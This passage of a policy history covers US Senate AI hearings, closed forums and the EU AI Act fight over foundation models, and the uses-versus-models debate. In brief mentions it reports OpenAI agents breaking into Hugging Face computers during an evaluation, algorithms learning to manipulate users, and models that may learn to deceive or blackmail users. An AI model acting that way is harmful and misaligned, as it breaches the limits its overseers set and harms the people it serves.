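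Near the end of the hearing, Marcus said that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk", though he did not think "that's where we are right now". Altman said that the focus on current risks had been appropriate, but that more capable systems were "maybe not super far" away and deserved time too. Blumenthal answered that the increased danger might be closer than many people appreciated.

The May hearing gave long-term danger only a few minutes, so it doesn't fit well with the finding in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that these hearings sidelined current harms. Criticism of the choice of witnesses is better founded. Two company executives and a professor spoke about workers, voters and children, but no one who had been refused a house or lost a job because of software testified.

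When Hawley listed the risks of AI "even in its current form" in the second round, he began with job losses. "And this isn't speculative", he said, because IBM had announced that it might lay off 7,800 people. He went on to invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinion, and damage to elections. He also asked whether the signatories of the pause letter were right. Marcus had signed it, but said what he really wanted to halt was release to 100 million people without outside review. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to in the next six months, and that safety standards mattered more than a pause of fixed length. Blumenthal said adversaries would not stop, and Booker said "nobody's pausing". Both doubted that a pause could work, but neither said the danger was not real.

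Hawley favored lawsuits because, he said, agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they are meant to watch. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. The threat of a $100 billion judgment might well make a company careful. But liability works best when a harm leaves an identifiable plaintiff and a solvent defendant, as when someone follows bad medical advice from a chatbot. It would work poorly after an engineered pandemic and not at all after extinction. Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade.

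### 25 July and 12 September

In May Blumenthal had spoken of job losses instead of extinction, but by 25 July he was describing both as dangers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) records him telling that day's hearing that the word he heard from people in Connecticut was "scary", and that they were riveted by "the science fiction image" of a device out of control, copying itself or creating pandemic viruses. He told the three witnesses that their written testimony had reinforced these fears with "objective, fact-based views", up to and including human extinction. "The future is not science fiction or fantasy", he said, and he wanted an agency that would research countermeasures against AI outside human control. He added, "The dangers are not just extinction but loss of jobs".

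The witnesses were Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Amodei described bias, privacy and misinformation as present risks, and truly autonomous systems that might threaten humanity as a long-term one. He focused on a medium-term risk, the misuse of biology. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require specialised knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks, and that this helps keep people safe. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether AI could supply that knowledge, and found that existing tools could fill in some of the steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that they would fill in all the steps, enabling many more people to carry out large-scale attacks.

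Amodei's warning was much better than Altman's in May because it included a mechanism, based on marginal risk, and a date that anyone could check, between mid-2025 and mid-2026. But he gave no probability, and he told the senators the study's conclusion without describing its tests, so they had to take the result on trust. He said he had briefed government officials, who all found it disquieting. He asked Congress to protect the supply chain for AI chips, require new models to pass safety tests before release, and pay for research on measurement. He wanted that research because, he admitted, testing was in its infancy and some bad behaviours were hard to find without first releasing a model widely, which creates the risk.

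Bengio said that he and other leading researchers had thought human-level intelligence was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could come "within a few years or decades". He worried about the shorter timelines, such as five years, because countermeasures would take longer than that. He wanted governments to look at who has access to powerful systems, whether the systems act as intended, how capable they are, and how much they can do in the world. He asked for licences, and for secure laboratories under multilateral oversight to study defences against rogue AI. He also cited Altman's testimony, but gave Altman's phrase "quite wrong" as "terribly wrong".

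Russell gave no date in his warning. He discussed how people can keep control over systems more powerful than themselves, and used social media as an example of losing it. Engineers told the algorithms to maximise clicks, he said, and the algorithms learned to do so by manipulating users. He said large language models are worse in this respect because nobody knows what objectives they have absorbed from imitating people. Among the rules he proposed was a kill switch for any system that breaks into other computers or replicates itself, and three years later OpenAI's agents broke into computers at Hugging Face.

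Blumenthal began his questions with a passage from Russell's written testimony about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who said in September 1933 that anyone who hoped to get power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Blumenthal took this as proof that people underestimate human ingenuity. The example is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses a danger because it sounds fantastic, but it shows only that eminent scientists can be wrong, and the scientists giving the warning in July were eminent too. Blumenthal then turned to the unimaginably short time horizon the witnesses had described and said that "part of that time horizon is our next election". He said that nothing focuses the attention of Congress like an election, and asked all three witnesses about threats to the one in 2024.

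The witnesses answered readily. Russell described a system that reads everything a person has published and writes disinformation for that person alone, then does it "for a million people before lunch". Bengio worried that anyone could cheaply retrain a publicly released model to act as a troll, and suggested that governments stop companies releasing more of the large ones. The change of subject did little harm to his case, because a limit on releases would also keep a model with dangerous biological knowledge out of circulation. Amodei recommended labels on synthetic pictures, which would not keep such a model out of circulation.

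Hawley listed workers, children, consumers and national security as his priorities for legislation. His "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI, and he spent his first round of questions on Google's stake in Anthropic, which press reports put at $300 million and at least 10%. In the fuller exchange in Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*, Hawley asked Amodei whether Google might build Anthropic's model into its search engine and use it to hold people's attention. Amodei replied that this was not happening at present and that he could not speak to the future. The only document Hawley entered into the record was a newspaper article about the toll that cleaning up ChatGPT took on human workers.

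Accounts of the July 25 hearing emphasized different topics. *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, praised a "substantive discussion of existential risks". *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, led with election security. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, stressed the role of Big Tech in smaller AI firms, supply chains and offshored jobs. Attendance had fallen from thirteen senators to five, although Blumenthal noted that many were travelling that day.

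On 12 September the subcommittee turned to drafting legislation, in a hearing subtitled "Legislating on Artificial Intelligence" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*). The witnesses were Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University (Miller 2023, *Transcript*). It was one of two Senate subcommittee hearings on AI that day. The next day the discussion moved behind closed doors.

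### The closed forums and the roadmap

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, had decided to educate senators through nine private meetings called AI Insight Forums. In June 2023, Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, objected in a letter to him written with the youth organisation Encode Justice. They argued that if senators had identified risks, Congress should record them and make them public. They also asked him to consider the people directly affected by badly designed systems.

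Schumer went ahead with the closed-door discussions. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain that technology executives got extraordinary access while neither the press nor the public could observe the discussions "or assess the claims being made". The Senate never released a comprehensive record. They add that a tally by the news site Tech Policy Press gave some insight into an imbalance in who was represented.

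After an inaugural session, the forums covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses, elections and democracy, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, safeguards against AI risks, and national security. *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, a commentary on their outcome, estimates that existential risk was a topic for at most part of the last two. That estimate is inferred from the agenda, and nobody outside the room can say how the time was spent.

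In May 2024, the bipartisan group of senators behind the forums released a roadmap. They wrote in its introduction that they had formed the group because they recognised AI's effects on the workforce, the questions it raised about existing law, the changes it would bring to national security and, last, "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios".

Most of the roadmap's proposals addressed matters other than the warnings. It called for at least $32 billion a year in emergency spending on AI innovation, for purposes including semiconductors, AI prizes, robotics, the government's own use of AI and election security. Some items did address the warnings. The senators wanted funds for the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its AI Safety Institute, which would develop tests, much as Amodei had asked in July. They also wanted money to assess how AI adds to chemical, biological, radiological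 and nuclear threats, and for safeguards against dangerous synthetic pathogens. As the commentary points out, the roadmap does not divide the money among the items, so it is impossible to tell how much the work on weapons threats would have received.

Hickok and Rotenberg say the roadmap contained little about the need for guardrails. Its emphasis seems to have been elsewhere, but it did ask committees to consider laws on deepfakes and child protection, and standards for AI in critical infrastructure.

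Their objection about untested claims is strong, and it applies to claims on every side. If an executive told a closed forum that models would soon help to make weapons, or that such talk was a fantasy, no biologist outside the room could reply. A public hearing does not guarantee a test either, and the senators who opened the questioning in July did not press Amodei on his study. But his forecast of two to three years is in the public record, so people have been able to compare it with events since then, which outsiders cannot do with a forecast made in a closed forum.

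Hickok and Rotenberg also argue that secrecy helped to sink legislation, because without public hearings neither the press nor the public understood the need to act. This argument is less convincing. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations, and ideas that senators discussed at length in open hearings, such as a licensing agency, did not become law in that Congress either. The bills that Hickok and Rotenberg name as failures dealt with deceptive AI in elections, transparency in political advertising, high-risk systems and personal data. Senators had recast the warnings in terms of most of these familiar issues, which had support from both parties. Blumenthal shifted his focus to the 2024 election, but no federal election law resulted. Because Congress also failed to legislate on dangers that were not in dispute, its failure to legislate on catastrophe is poor evidence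 that members disbelieved in it.

### Disbelief, acceptance or translation

Congress often accepted the warnings in words but mostly recast them as other concerns. In the May hearing, no senator told a witness that the danger was imaginary. Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall companies ever pleading for regulation like this. Marcus, a critic of OpenAI, told the senators that Altman's fears were visibly sincere. Suspicion about the motives behind the warnings, common in the public debate that summer, came up mainly as a concern about how regulation would be designed, when Marcus warned of regulatory capture.

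In the May hearing, at least, resistance focused on the proposal for a new agency and had little to do with the charge that the danger was speculative. Hawley expected an agency to fall under the industry's control. Montgomery thought existing regulators could do much of the work, and Blumenthal, who favoured a new agency, warned that companies would "run circles" around it if it lacked money and scientists. All of these objections would stand even if everyone agreed that catastrophe was likely.

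Hearing transcripts show what members asked, in what order, and what they dropped, but they are a poor guide to what members believed. Senators are polite to witnesses who have come a long way, and the chair picks the witnesses. A member who thought the whole subject absurd also had little reason to attend. Six of the Judiciary Committee's ten Republicans missed the May hearing, compared with two of its eleven Democrats, though a rival hearing on AI in government that morning may also explain some absences. Transcripts can also contain errors. The unofficial July transcript has Blumenthal worrying about "human extension" where the official one has "human extinction".

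Much of Congress's response to the warnings also took place in private. Blumenthal and Booker had both met Altman privately before the May hearing. Blumenthal said he knew as a member of the Armed Services Committee that classified briefings on AI and national security "have abounded", and that the subcommittee would not deal with those threats that day. Senators who asked only about elections in public may therefore have been hearing about weapons in classified briefings, and some who thanked Altman for his candour may have privately dismissed his warnings.

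## Brussels, 2021 to 2025: a law about uses meets general-purpose models

When Altman testified in Washington, the EU already had a draft law, the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by purpose. It would ban a few uses, place heavy requirements on high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants, and place few or none on the rest.

Regulating AI by its use suits a product with one job. The maker of software that screens job applicants knows what could go wrong, and can test whether it rejects more women than men. The maker of a foundation model has no such defined set of risks to test for, because one customer uses the model to write birthday poems, another to rank job applications, and someone else may ask it about nerve agents. A bank that used it to judge borrowers would fall under the Act, but the supplier never meant it for banking,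 or for anything else in particular. The 2021 draft contained nothing on such models. Taylor Wessing, a law firm that followed the negotiations, attributed the omission to how few people had heard of them at the time.

### From the purpose to the model

The Council's presidency rotates among the governments every six months, and each of the next three presidencies tried to fill the gap. In late 2021, Slovenia added an article under which a general-purpose system brought no duties unless somebody sold or used it for a purpose that the Act already covered. France took over in January 2022 and attached some duties to any general-purpose system that people might use as a high-risk system or as part of one. The Czech presidency wanted such systems to meet every duty that applied to high-risk systems.

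The word "might" makes this approach too broad. A model that can write a letter can also rank job applications, so almost any general model could qualify. In spring 2023, founders of European start-ups complained in Sifted's *EU's new AI law could decimate generative AI on the continent* that language models would face the highest level of scrutiny even where nobody used them for anything as sensitive as hiring. The complaint was fair, because the law was supposed to regulate AI according to its use.

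In April 2023, critics concerned with present harms asked the EU not to exempt general-purpose AI, in a brief published by the AI Now Institute, an American research group. A few weeks earlier, the "Stochastic Parrots" group had similarly called for duties on developers. Parliament adopted its position in June. Article 28b of that position introduced the term "foundation model" into the legal text and gave developers of such models duties regardless of risk category.

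In Brussels, the dispute over present and future harms divided people differently from the dispute over whether to regulate uses or models. People who thought talk of extinction was a distraction wanted rules on models. The loudest opponents of those rules were companies that built models and the governments that hoped those companies would succeed.

### The three governments object

Spain held the presidency in the autumn of 2023 and negotiated with Parliament on behalf of the 27 governments. After a session on 24 October, the two sides seemed close to agreeing on a system of tiers, with stricter duties for the most powerful models, most of which came from outside Europe. Parliament had given up its plan to apply the same rules to every foundation model.

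On 9 November the Council's telecommunications working party met in private to discuss the plan, and France, Germany and Italy objected to any rules on foundation models. The next day Parliament's negotiators walked out of a technical meeting because the Spanish presidency no longer had a clear mandate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Kai Zenner, who advised the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he would have put the law's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%" when he left the room. Five days later he put them at even. The three countries have almost half the EU's population, so they needed only one more government to block the law.

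On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They wrote that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", and that the risks lay "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that, in practice, the law's stricter rules could apply to ChatGPT, the product, but not to GPT-4, the underlying model.

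The governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for the models themselves. Each developer would have to publish a model card with details such as the number of parameters, the intended use, the known limitations, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A new governance body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first. If developers repeatedly broke their transparency commitments over an observation period and did not correct themselves, the EU could design sanctions after an impact assessment.

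The governments do not mention extinction in the paper or call any danger hypothetical. They object that the law regulates the wrong thing, and a person who thought catastrophe likely could have signed the paper. But their remedy does not fit well with their premise. If the risks lay only in applications, the governments would have had no reason to ask a model's developer for bias studies and red-teaming results, or to want security "of the foundation models against abuse", as they did. They had accepted that some faults start in the model, but they resisted a binding duty enforced by fines.

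Voss said much the same in a post that week. He wrote that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information, which was exactly what Parliament was asking for. A Parliament official, speaking anonymously in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023), called the paper "a declaration of war". Reuters had expected the paper to speed up the talks, in a report that Euronews ran as *EU AI Act* (2023).

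The governments also opposed the tiers. The Decoder reported their worry that customers would trust smaller European providers less if the rules bound only the big, mainly American ones. The European firms, however, were warning that regulation would cost them business.

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

The two companies that mattered most were Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Mistral, a Paris start-up whose founders came from DeepMind and Meta, raised €105 million within four weeks of its launch in 2023. Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had backing from SAP and Bosch. According to Taylor Wessing, both feared that heavy rules on foundation models would leave them at a massive disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors just as they were catching up. Opponents of the tiers also argued that they were a "regulation within regulation" that undermined the Act's method.

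In November 2023, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued on principle that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2023). People can write malware in the C programming language, he said, but governments ban the malware and strengthen networks instead of regulating the language. He added that nothing in the behaviour of foundation models justified a change in the regulatory framework.

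The comparison with engines works poorly, since EU law limits emissions from the engines of excavators and generators whatever the machine is used for. The C language is a closer match. Nobody blames its designers for viruses, because a programming language doesn't teach a programmer how to break into computers, but a model may give its users knowledge they lack. Mistral's first release, Mistral 7B, would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, while chatbots from Meta, OpenAI and Google refused. "It was not a mistake", Mensch said in Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He thought the safest method was to build a model that answers everything and then instruct it what not to answer. He held application makers responsible for that step, but thought Mistral should supply the tools.

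Bomb-making instructions are not hard to find elsewhere, so Mistral 7B probably added little risk. Mensch may well have been right that no 2023 model behaved in a way that called for new law, but that claim depends on evidence and has to be checked again with each generation of models. No test result would refute his claim that the law should not regulate a model without a use.

Mensch did not need to deny catastrophic risk to make either argument, but he was dismissive of it. Fortune (2024) reported that he described the fascination of leading technology figures with AI surpassing humans as "very religious". In a profile that year he told the TIME reporter Henshall that he saw no risk in open-sourcing models, only benefits. On another occasion he dismissed extreme risks as science fiction and speeches about them as a deliberate diversion. He worried instead that a few companies could use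 AI to influence how people think and vote. DAIR's researchers had also complained of concentrated power, but they would hardly have concluded that models should go unregulated.

Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022, became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024. He told Sifted that the AI Act could kill Mistral because European start-ups lacked the resources to handle the added administrative burden, as ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* recounts. In sworn testimony years later, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), he told a French parliamentary inquiry that regulation would unfortunately always arrive too late, and that Europeans who wanted their values to count needed companies able to rival the American ones.

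That argument does not depend on whether AI could ever kill anyone. It also leaves open what to do if the European champion's own model turned out to be dangerous. O's complaint about the burden was weaker against the October tiers than against Parliament's June text, which had covered every foundation model. Under the tiers, a small company would have escaped the strictest duties until it built a very large model.

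The governments' motives are harder to establish. Taylor Wessing attributed their change of mind to pressure from national AI companies, and O was a close ally of President Emmanuel Macron. France's reversal is striking because its 2022 Council presidency first attached duties to general-purpose systems, and O was a minister for most of that presidency. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told O on X that former officeholders should not engage in politics on their old portfolio. Mistral's opponents later learned from MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that the company had been negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it campaigned, which hurt its image as Europe's independent alternative.

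European industry more broadly also lobbied hard against rules on foundation models. ITPro's *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence”* describes a statement, joined by the trade group DigitalEurope, that objected to how the rules would affect organisations that use the models. Governments often want national champions even without being lobbied, and Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, said openly that Europe should regulate applications and not technology "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide".

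Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies avoid regulation in a new way, by flooding the debate with potential future risks rather than sowing doubt about evidence of harm as tobacco companies did. Mistral's campaign does not fit that theory well. It did not use future risks, and its chief executive's claim that nothing in the models' behaviour justified new rules is closer to the tobacco companies' method.

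### Who can repair a fault in the model

The most substantial answer to the joint paper came from people concerned with the companies that buy models. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, drew on law and economics, a school often skeptical of regulation. In his *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), he argued that leaving foundation models out of the law shifts the burden to downstream firms, and that "fixing the error in the deployment a thousand times" is worse than fixing it once at the source. The developer is the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, and economists usually want the law to place the duty on that party.

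Suppose a model has learned from its training data to rate applicants with foreign names lower. A small company that builds recruitment software on the model can find the problem through testing, then add filters or look for another supplier. But it can't see the training data, and if it has access only through the developer's website, it can retrain the model only to a limited extent. Each of the developer's other customers would have to discover the same fault separately. In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Jascha Bareis wrote that the joint paper would move compliance and liability from the biggest AI companies to thousands of users, public agencies and small businesses. He also asked how a rule can be mandatory when nobody enforces it.

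Some people in the Brussels debate doubted the dramatic claims about AI but still supported regulating it. Bareis, for example, thought the industry had used an "alarmist and messianic" story of disruption to press regulators, and that nothing the big technology companies had invented so far deserved to be called a social revolution. He still wanted strict rules on the models, because a flaw in one would spread into health care, education and social benefits.

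Small businesses were on both sides. Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini reported in *The fight for the AI Act* that the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 businesses, had advised Europe's leaders to regulate foundation models. He heads AI4People, an institute that campaigned for Parliament's text, so he had reason to stress this. But the advice fits small firms' interests, since most buy models and very few build them. By 2026 O himself was among the buyers, running a French education company of about thirty people that, he told the inquiry, specialises models it does not produce.

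Baracchi Bonvicini also writes that Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Act, publicly denounced the three governments' positions. ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023) reports that Agnès Callamard, Amnesty International's secretary general, told the three governments not to bow to the industry's claims and called the choice between innovation and regulation a false one. On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that a weakened or failed Act would be a "historic failure".

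Mistral had a partial answer on repairs. It releases its models openly, so customers can download and retrain them, which OpenAI's customers cannot do with GPT-4. That makes Mensch's division of responsibility more reasonable for his own products than for most. But the same access also helps people with bad intentions, and when they are the users, there is no responsible firm downstream to make repairs. Hacker pointed to studies showing that anyone who can download a model can easily remove its safety layers, and he would have banned the open release even of models much smaller than GPT-4 because of the threat of malware and biological or chemical terrorism.

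Hacker cited a study by The Future Society, a think tank, which estimated that complying with rules on models would cost roughly 1% of total development costs for models somewhat below GPT-4's level. He concluded that Mistral and Aleph Alpha could afford it. That estimate predates any actual compliance. Some compliance costs are also about the same for large and small models, so they would take a bigger share of a cheap model's budget. This is a decent argument for tiered rules, which the three governments had rejected.

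### "Systemic risk" and the December deal

The Commission had proposed a compromise on 19 November, the day after the joint paper circulated. The text replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". It kept a tier of extra duties for models that posed a "systemic risk", which the EU would at first measure by computing power. The model cards came from the three governments' position and the tiers from Parliament's.

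The last round of talks began on 6 December. By early the next morning, IAPP reported, the negotiators had provisional terms on general-purpose models, the issue over which the law had nearly failed in November. Police use of AI then held up the deal until the night of 8 December.

Under the deal, developers of all general-purpose models had to meet transparency and copyright requirements, with exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models that posed a systemic risk also had to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, secure them against attack and report their energy use. A model fell into this group by default if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold California later chose.

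This arrangement let members with quite different fears vote for the same text, because "systemic risk" could mean disinformation to one and engineered pathogens to another. Nobody had to agree that AI might end the species, or even kill sixty people, because the threshold counts arithmetic operations. The main duties were to test and report. These are easier to defend against the charge of speculation than a ban, since a developer who finds nothing alarming has lost only some time and money. These advantages probably helped the term survive, but the sessions were closed, so it is a guess that anyone chose it for them.

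The deal set a numerical threshold that had little to do with danger. Hacker thought that only GPT-4, and possibly Gemini and one or two others, exceeded it, and he wanted it ten times lower. Two days after the deal, Mistral openly released Mixtral 8x7B, a fairly small model that rivalled or beat GPT-3.5 on many benchmarks, according to his *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). From the other side, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, which has funding from several of the largest technology companies, said the EU should have paused until it better understood what it was regulating (Fortune, 2023).

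### The 2025 Code of Practice

The negotiators left much of the decision about what to look for in models above the threshold to a code of practice, which developers could follow to show that they complied with the Act. Hacker had welcomed the idea as a way to draw on the industry's expertise. Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who led Parliament's team, had been less keen. Three weeks before the deal, he suggested that leaving the rules on foundation models to a later body might break the deadlock, but added that "delegating is not the desired scenario", as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported.

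By 2025 Mistral's tone had changed a little. In March Mensch still thought the Act was perhaps premature and too focused on technology, but he called it workable and said it was not Europe's biggest problem (Bertuzzi, *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*, 2025). In early July Mistral nevertheless joined more than 45 business leaders in asking for a two-year "clock stop" (Sifted, *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act*, 2025). The Code came out a week later, and Meta refused to sign it.

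The argument over the code of practice was about which risks developers had to assess. Civil-society groups and MEPs objected that assessing harms to people's rights had become optional, while assessing loss of human control was still required. They had a good case under the wording of the Act, which includes damage to fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk. The outcome must also have been galling for anyone who had spent 2023 saying that documented harms should come first. The largest developers now had to assess a danger these critics had called a fantasy, but could choose whether to assess discrimination.

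The list can be defended with roughly the same argument that France, Germany and Italy had made for exempting models altogether. Discrimination mostly happens when somebody uses a system to hire or to lend, and the Act's rules on high-risk uses already cover that. Loss of control would come from the model itself, and rules on recruitment software would not address it. This division is sensible, but the small recruitment firm Hacker described must still test for a bias that it did not cause and may not be able to remove. Even the three governments, which argued that the risks lay in the applications, had wanted developers to publish their studies on bias.

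## Regulating uses and not models: the argument and the replies, 2023 to 2026

IBM made much the same argument to the US Senate six months before France, Germany and Italy told their EU partners that the risks of AI lay in its applications. Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery*, compared AI with a wrench. People use wrenches to assemble desks and to build aeroplanes, and the rules for those products have little to do with the wrench. She called regulating AI apart from its applications "a serious error". She asked Congress instead for "precision regulation", with strict rules for uses that can do serious harm, such as deciding who gets credit, housing or a job, and light ones for a chatbot that recommends restaurants. Companies would have to assess how a high-risk system affects the public and test it for bias.

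Three weeks later Montgomery (2023), in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, added that AI needed no new liability framework, because judges could settle most questions with existing common law. She wanted expert agencies, not private lawsuits, to enforce any new rules, and federal law to override state laws on the same concerns.

Andrew Ng made a sharper version of the argument at the eighth of Chuck Schumer's private forums, on 6 December 2023. In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, which Schumer's office published in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, Ng complained of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" and distinguished a technology from its applications. In his account, Nikola Tesla's electric motor was a technology, while a blender or an electric car that contains the motor is an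 application, and a regulator can list its benefits and risks. An AI model that engineers are testing in a company's data centre, with no users yet, is also a technology, "essentially a piece of math". It becomes an application when somebody builds it into something like a program for medical diagnosis.

Biden's executive order that autumn had used the amount of computation behind a model as a measure of its risk. Ng objected that this was like regulating motors by horsepower. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, he argued, but either can run the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory, so regulation should target the weapon. He proposed grading applications by how dangerous they are and how many people they reach, since a chatbot with 100 million users can spread more falsehoods than one with 100 users.

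Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, brought the argument to the second Trump administration. According to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026), top White House officials and senior Republican aides regularly call the firm before any other outsider when considering moves that could affect technology companies' AI plans. Writing for the firm in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argued that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but has no separate code for making hammers. He added that lawmakers imposed no duties on the protocols underlying the web and email either, and people who used them to break the law were still held responsible. Because fraud and discrimination are illegal with or without AI, he wanted governments to train prosecutors and enforce existing laws.

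The combined case for regulating uses is stronger than the analogies made for it. Whoever deploys a model knows whether it will be used for something like judging mortgage applications, and the developer usually doesn't. Most of the terrible things a person could do with a model are already crimes. Compliance is hardest for small firms, as European start-ups had complained. A developer that lets anyone download its model also can't supervise the people who use it, so the only sure way to meet a duty to prevent misuse is not to release the model. In *How Should AI Be Regulated*, a16z staff say that uncertainty about the rules already discourages open releases and pushes researchers towards Chinese models. The firm invests in companies that such rules would burden, but its interest doesn't change the burden on a small company.

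### Ng's estimate of the danger

Ng's case for regulating uses did not depend on how likely catastrophe was, but he also argued that the danger was remote and, unlike Amodei in July, quantified it.

Ng split one scenario, in which AI wipes out humanity within 100 years, into steps. He put the chance that a leading AI system goes rogue with a goal that involves killing everyone below 0.1%, the chance that other leading systems fail to notice or stop it below 1%, and the chance that it then gains the means, such as nuclear weapons, also below 1%. Multiplying these upper bounds gives one in ten million per century, or about one extinction in a billion years. Price, the philosopher who put the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger, later suggested the same figure as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. If Ng's estimate is right, the risk falls within Price's limit and the two have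 little to disagree about.

Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of his assumptions debatable. If each of the three guesses is ten times too low, his answer is a thousand times too low and the risk is one in ten thousand. He based the first guess on the good behaviour of "today's advanced AI systems" but applied it to a whole century. For the second, he treated other AI systems as independent guards, but systems trained in similar ways may share a fault. The calculation also covers only one route to extinction, so it cannot give the total risk.

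He gave no number for biological weapons or cyberattacks, the harms that later bills named. He wrote that ChatGPT can give sound advice on winning an Olympic medal, but that winning one is still very hard. Most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to think the same about making a bioweapon with AI's help. He wanted Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Energy to work out these risks step by step, much as Amodei had requested.

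### Where the comparison with tools breaks down

A frontier model might replace the microbiologist in a weapons laboratory, which a motor doesn't do. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness told a Canadian committee that some of the more extreme risks "irreducibly, come from the model". The witness said that regulating the uses of a general-purpose system one by one is a "losing game of whac-a-mole" because nobody can count them. For other risks, the witness wanted rules on applications, and thought that regulating models and regulating applications were complementary.

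A list of forbidden uses adds little protection against a danger of this kind, because releasing a pathogen to kill people is already a crime. Like the lawsuits that Hawley favoured, prosecution comes after the harm. The threat of prosecution deters many people, but not an attacker who expects to die or never to be found. Governments don't license hammers, because a person with a hammer can't kill very many people, but they do control explosives, even though blowing people up is already illegal.

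Developers are also much easier for regulators to reach than users. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, put the number of American companies building the most advanced systems at five to ten. One such system may have hundreds of millions of users. Montgomery had written that rules should fall on "those entities that are best equipped to remediate problems", a principle that supports this reply. That entity may be the employer when a hiring decision is biased, but, as Hacker argued in Brussels, it is usually the developer when training put the fault into the model.

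Open release makes timing matter more, because once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, nobody can recall the copies. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, submitted to the same forum as Ng's, defended openness on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz. He argued that when thousands of people can read a program's code, they find and fix its flaws. This is a fair point about ordinary software, but a person who reads a model's weights sees billions of numbers, and no repair will reach a copy whose owner wants to keep the flaw. The problem of explaining how models reach their conclusions was also still unsolved, although Casado wrote that recent advances had solved it. Nineteen months later, Ball and Ramakrishnan still called the nature of models' dangerous properties "murky and contested".

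Because a released model cannot be recalled, model-based rules have to work before publication. They also bind only developers within the legislature's jurisdiction. According to a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup*, powerful open models are already available from abroad, including China, and developers can adapt them outside American jurisdiction.

Another weakness of Ng's distinction is that a model without users counts as technology, so his rules don't apply while its developer tests it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an evaluation. A developer might also keep a powerful model for its own purposes, such as trading on financial markets, and never have a customer. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that training may give a model a tendency to deceive people. Its users could hardly detect this or guard against it, and they would be the victims if it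 blackmailed them.

The claim that use-based rules are lighter is also doubtful. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required developers, distributors and larger corporate users to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and much else. According to the paper, the bill's definitions were so loose that a company advertising a job on social media might have needed both documents, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement.

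That example weakens IBM's version of the argument, which puts duties on deployers in advance, but not Perault's, which relies on punishing people who break existing laws. Perault's version works worst against mass harm and attackers nobody can find.

### An attack on a hospital network

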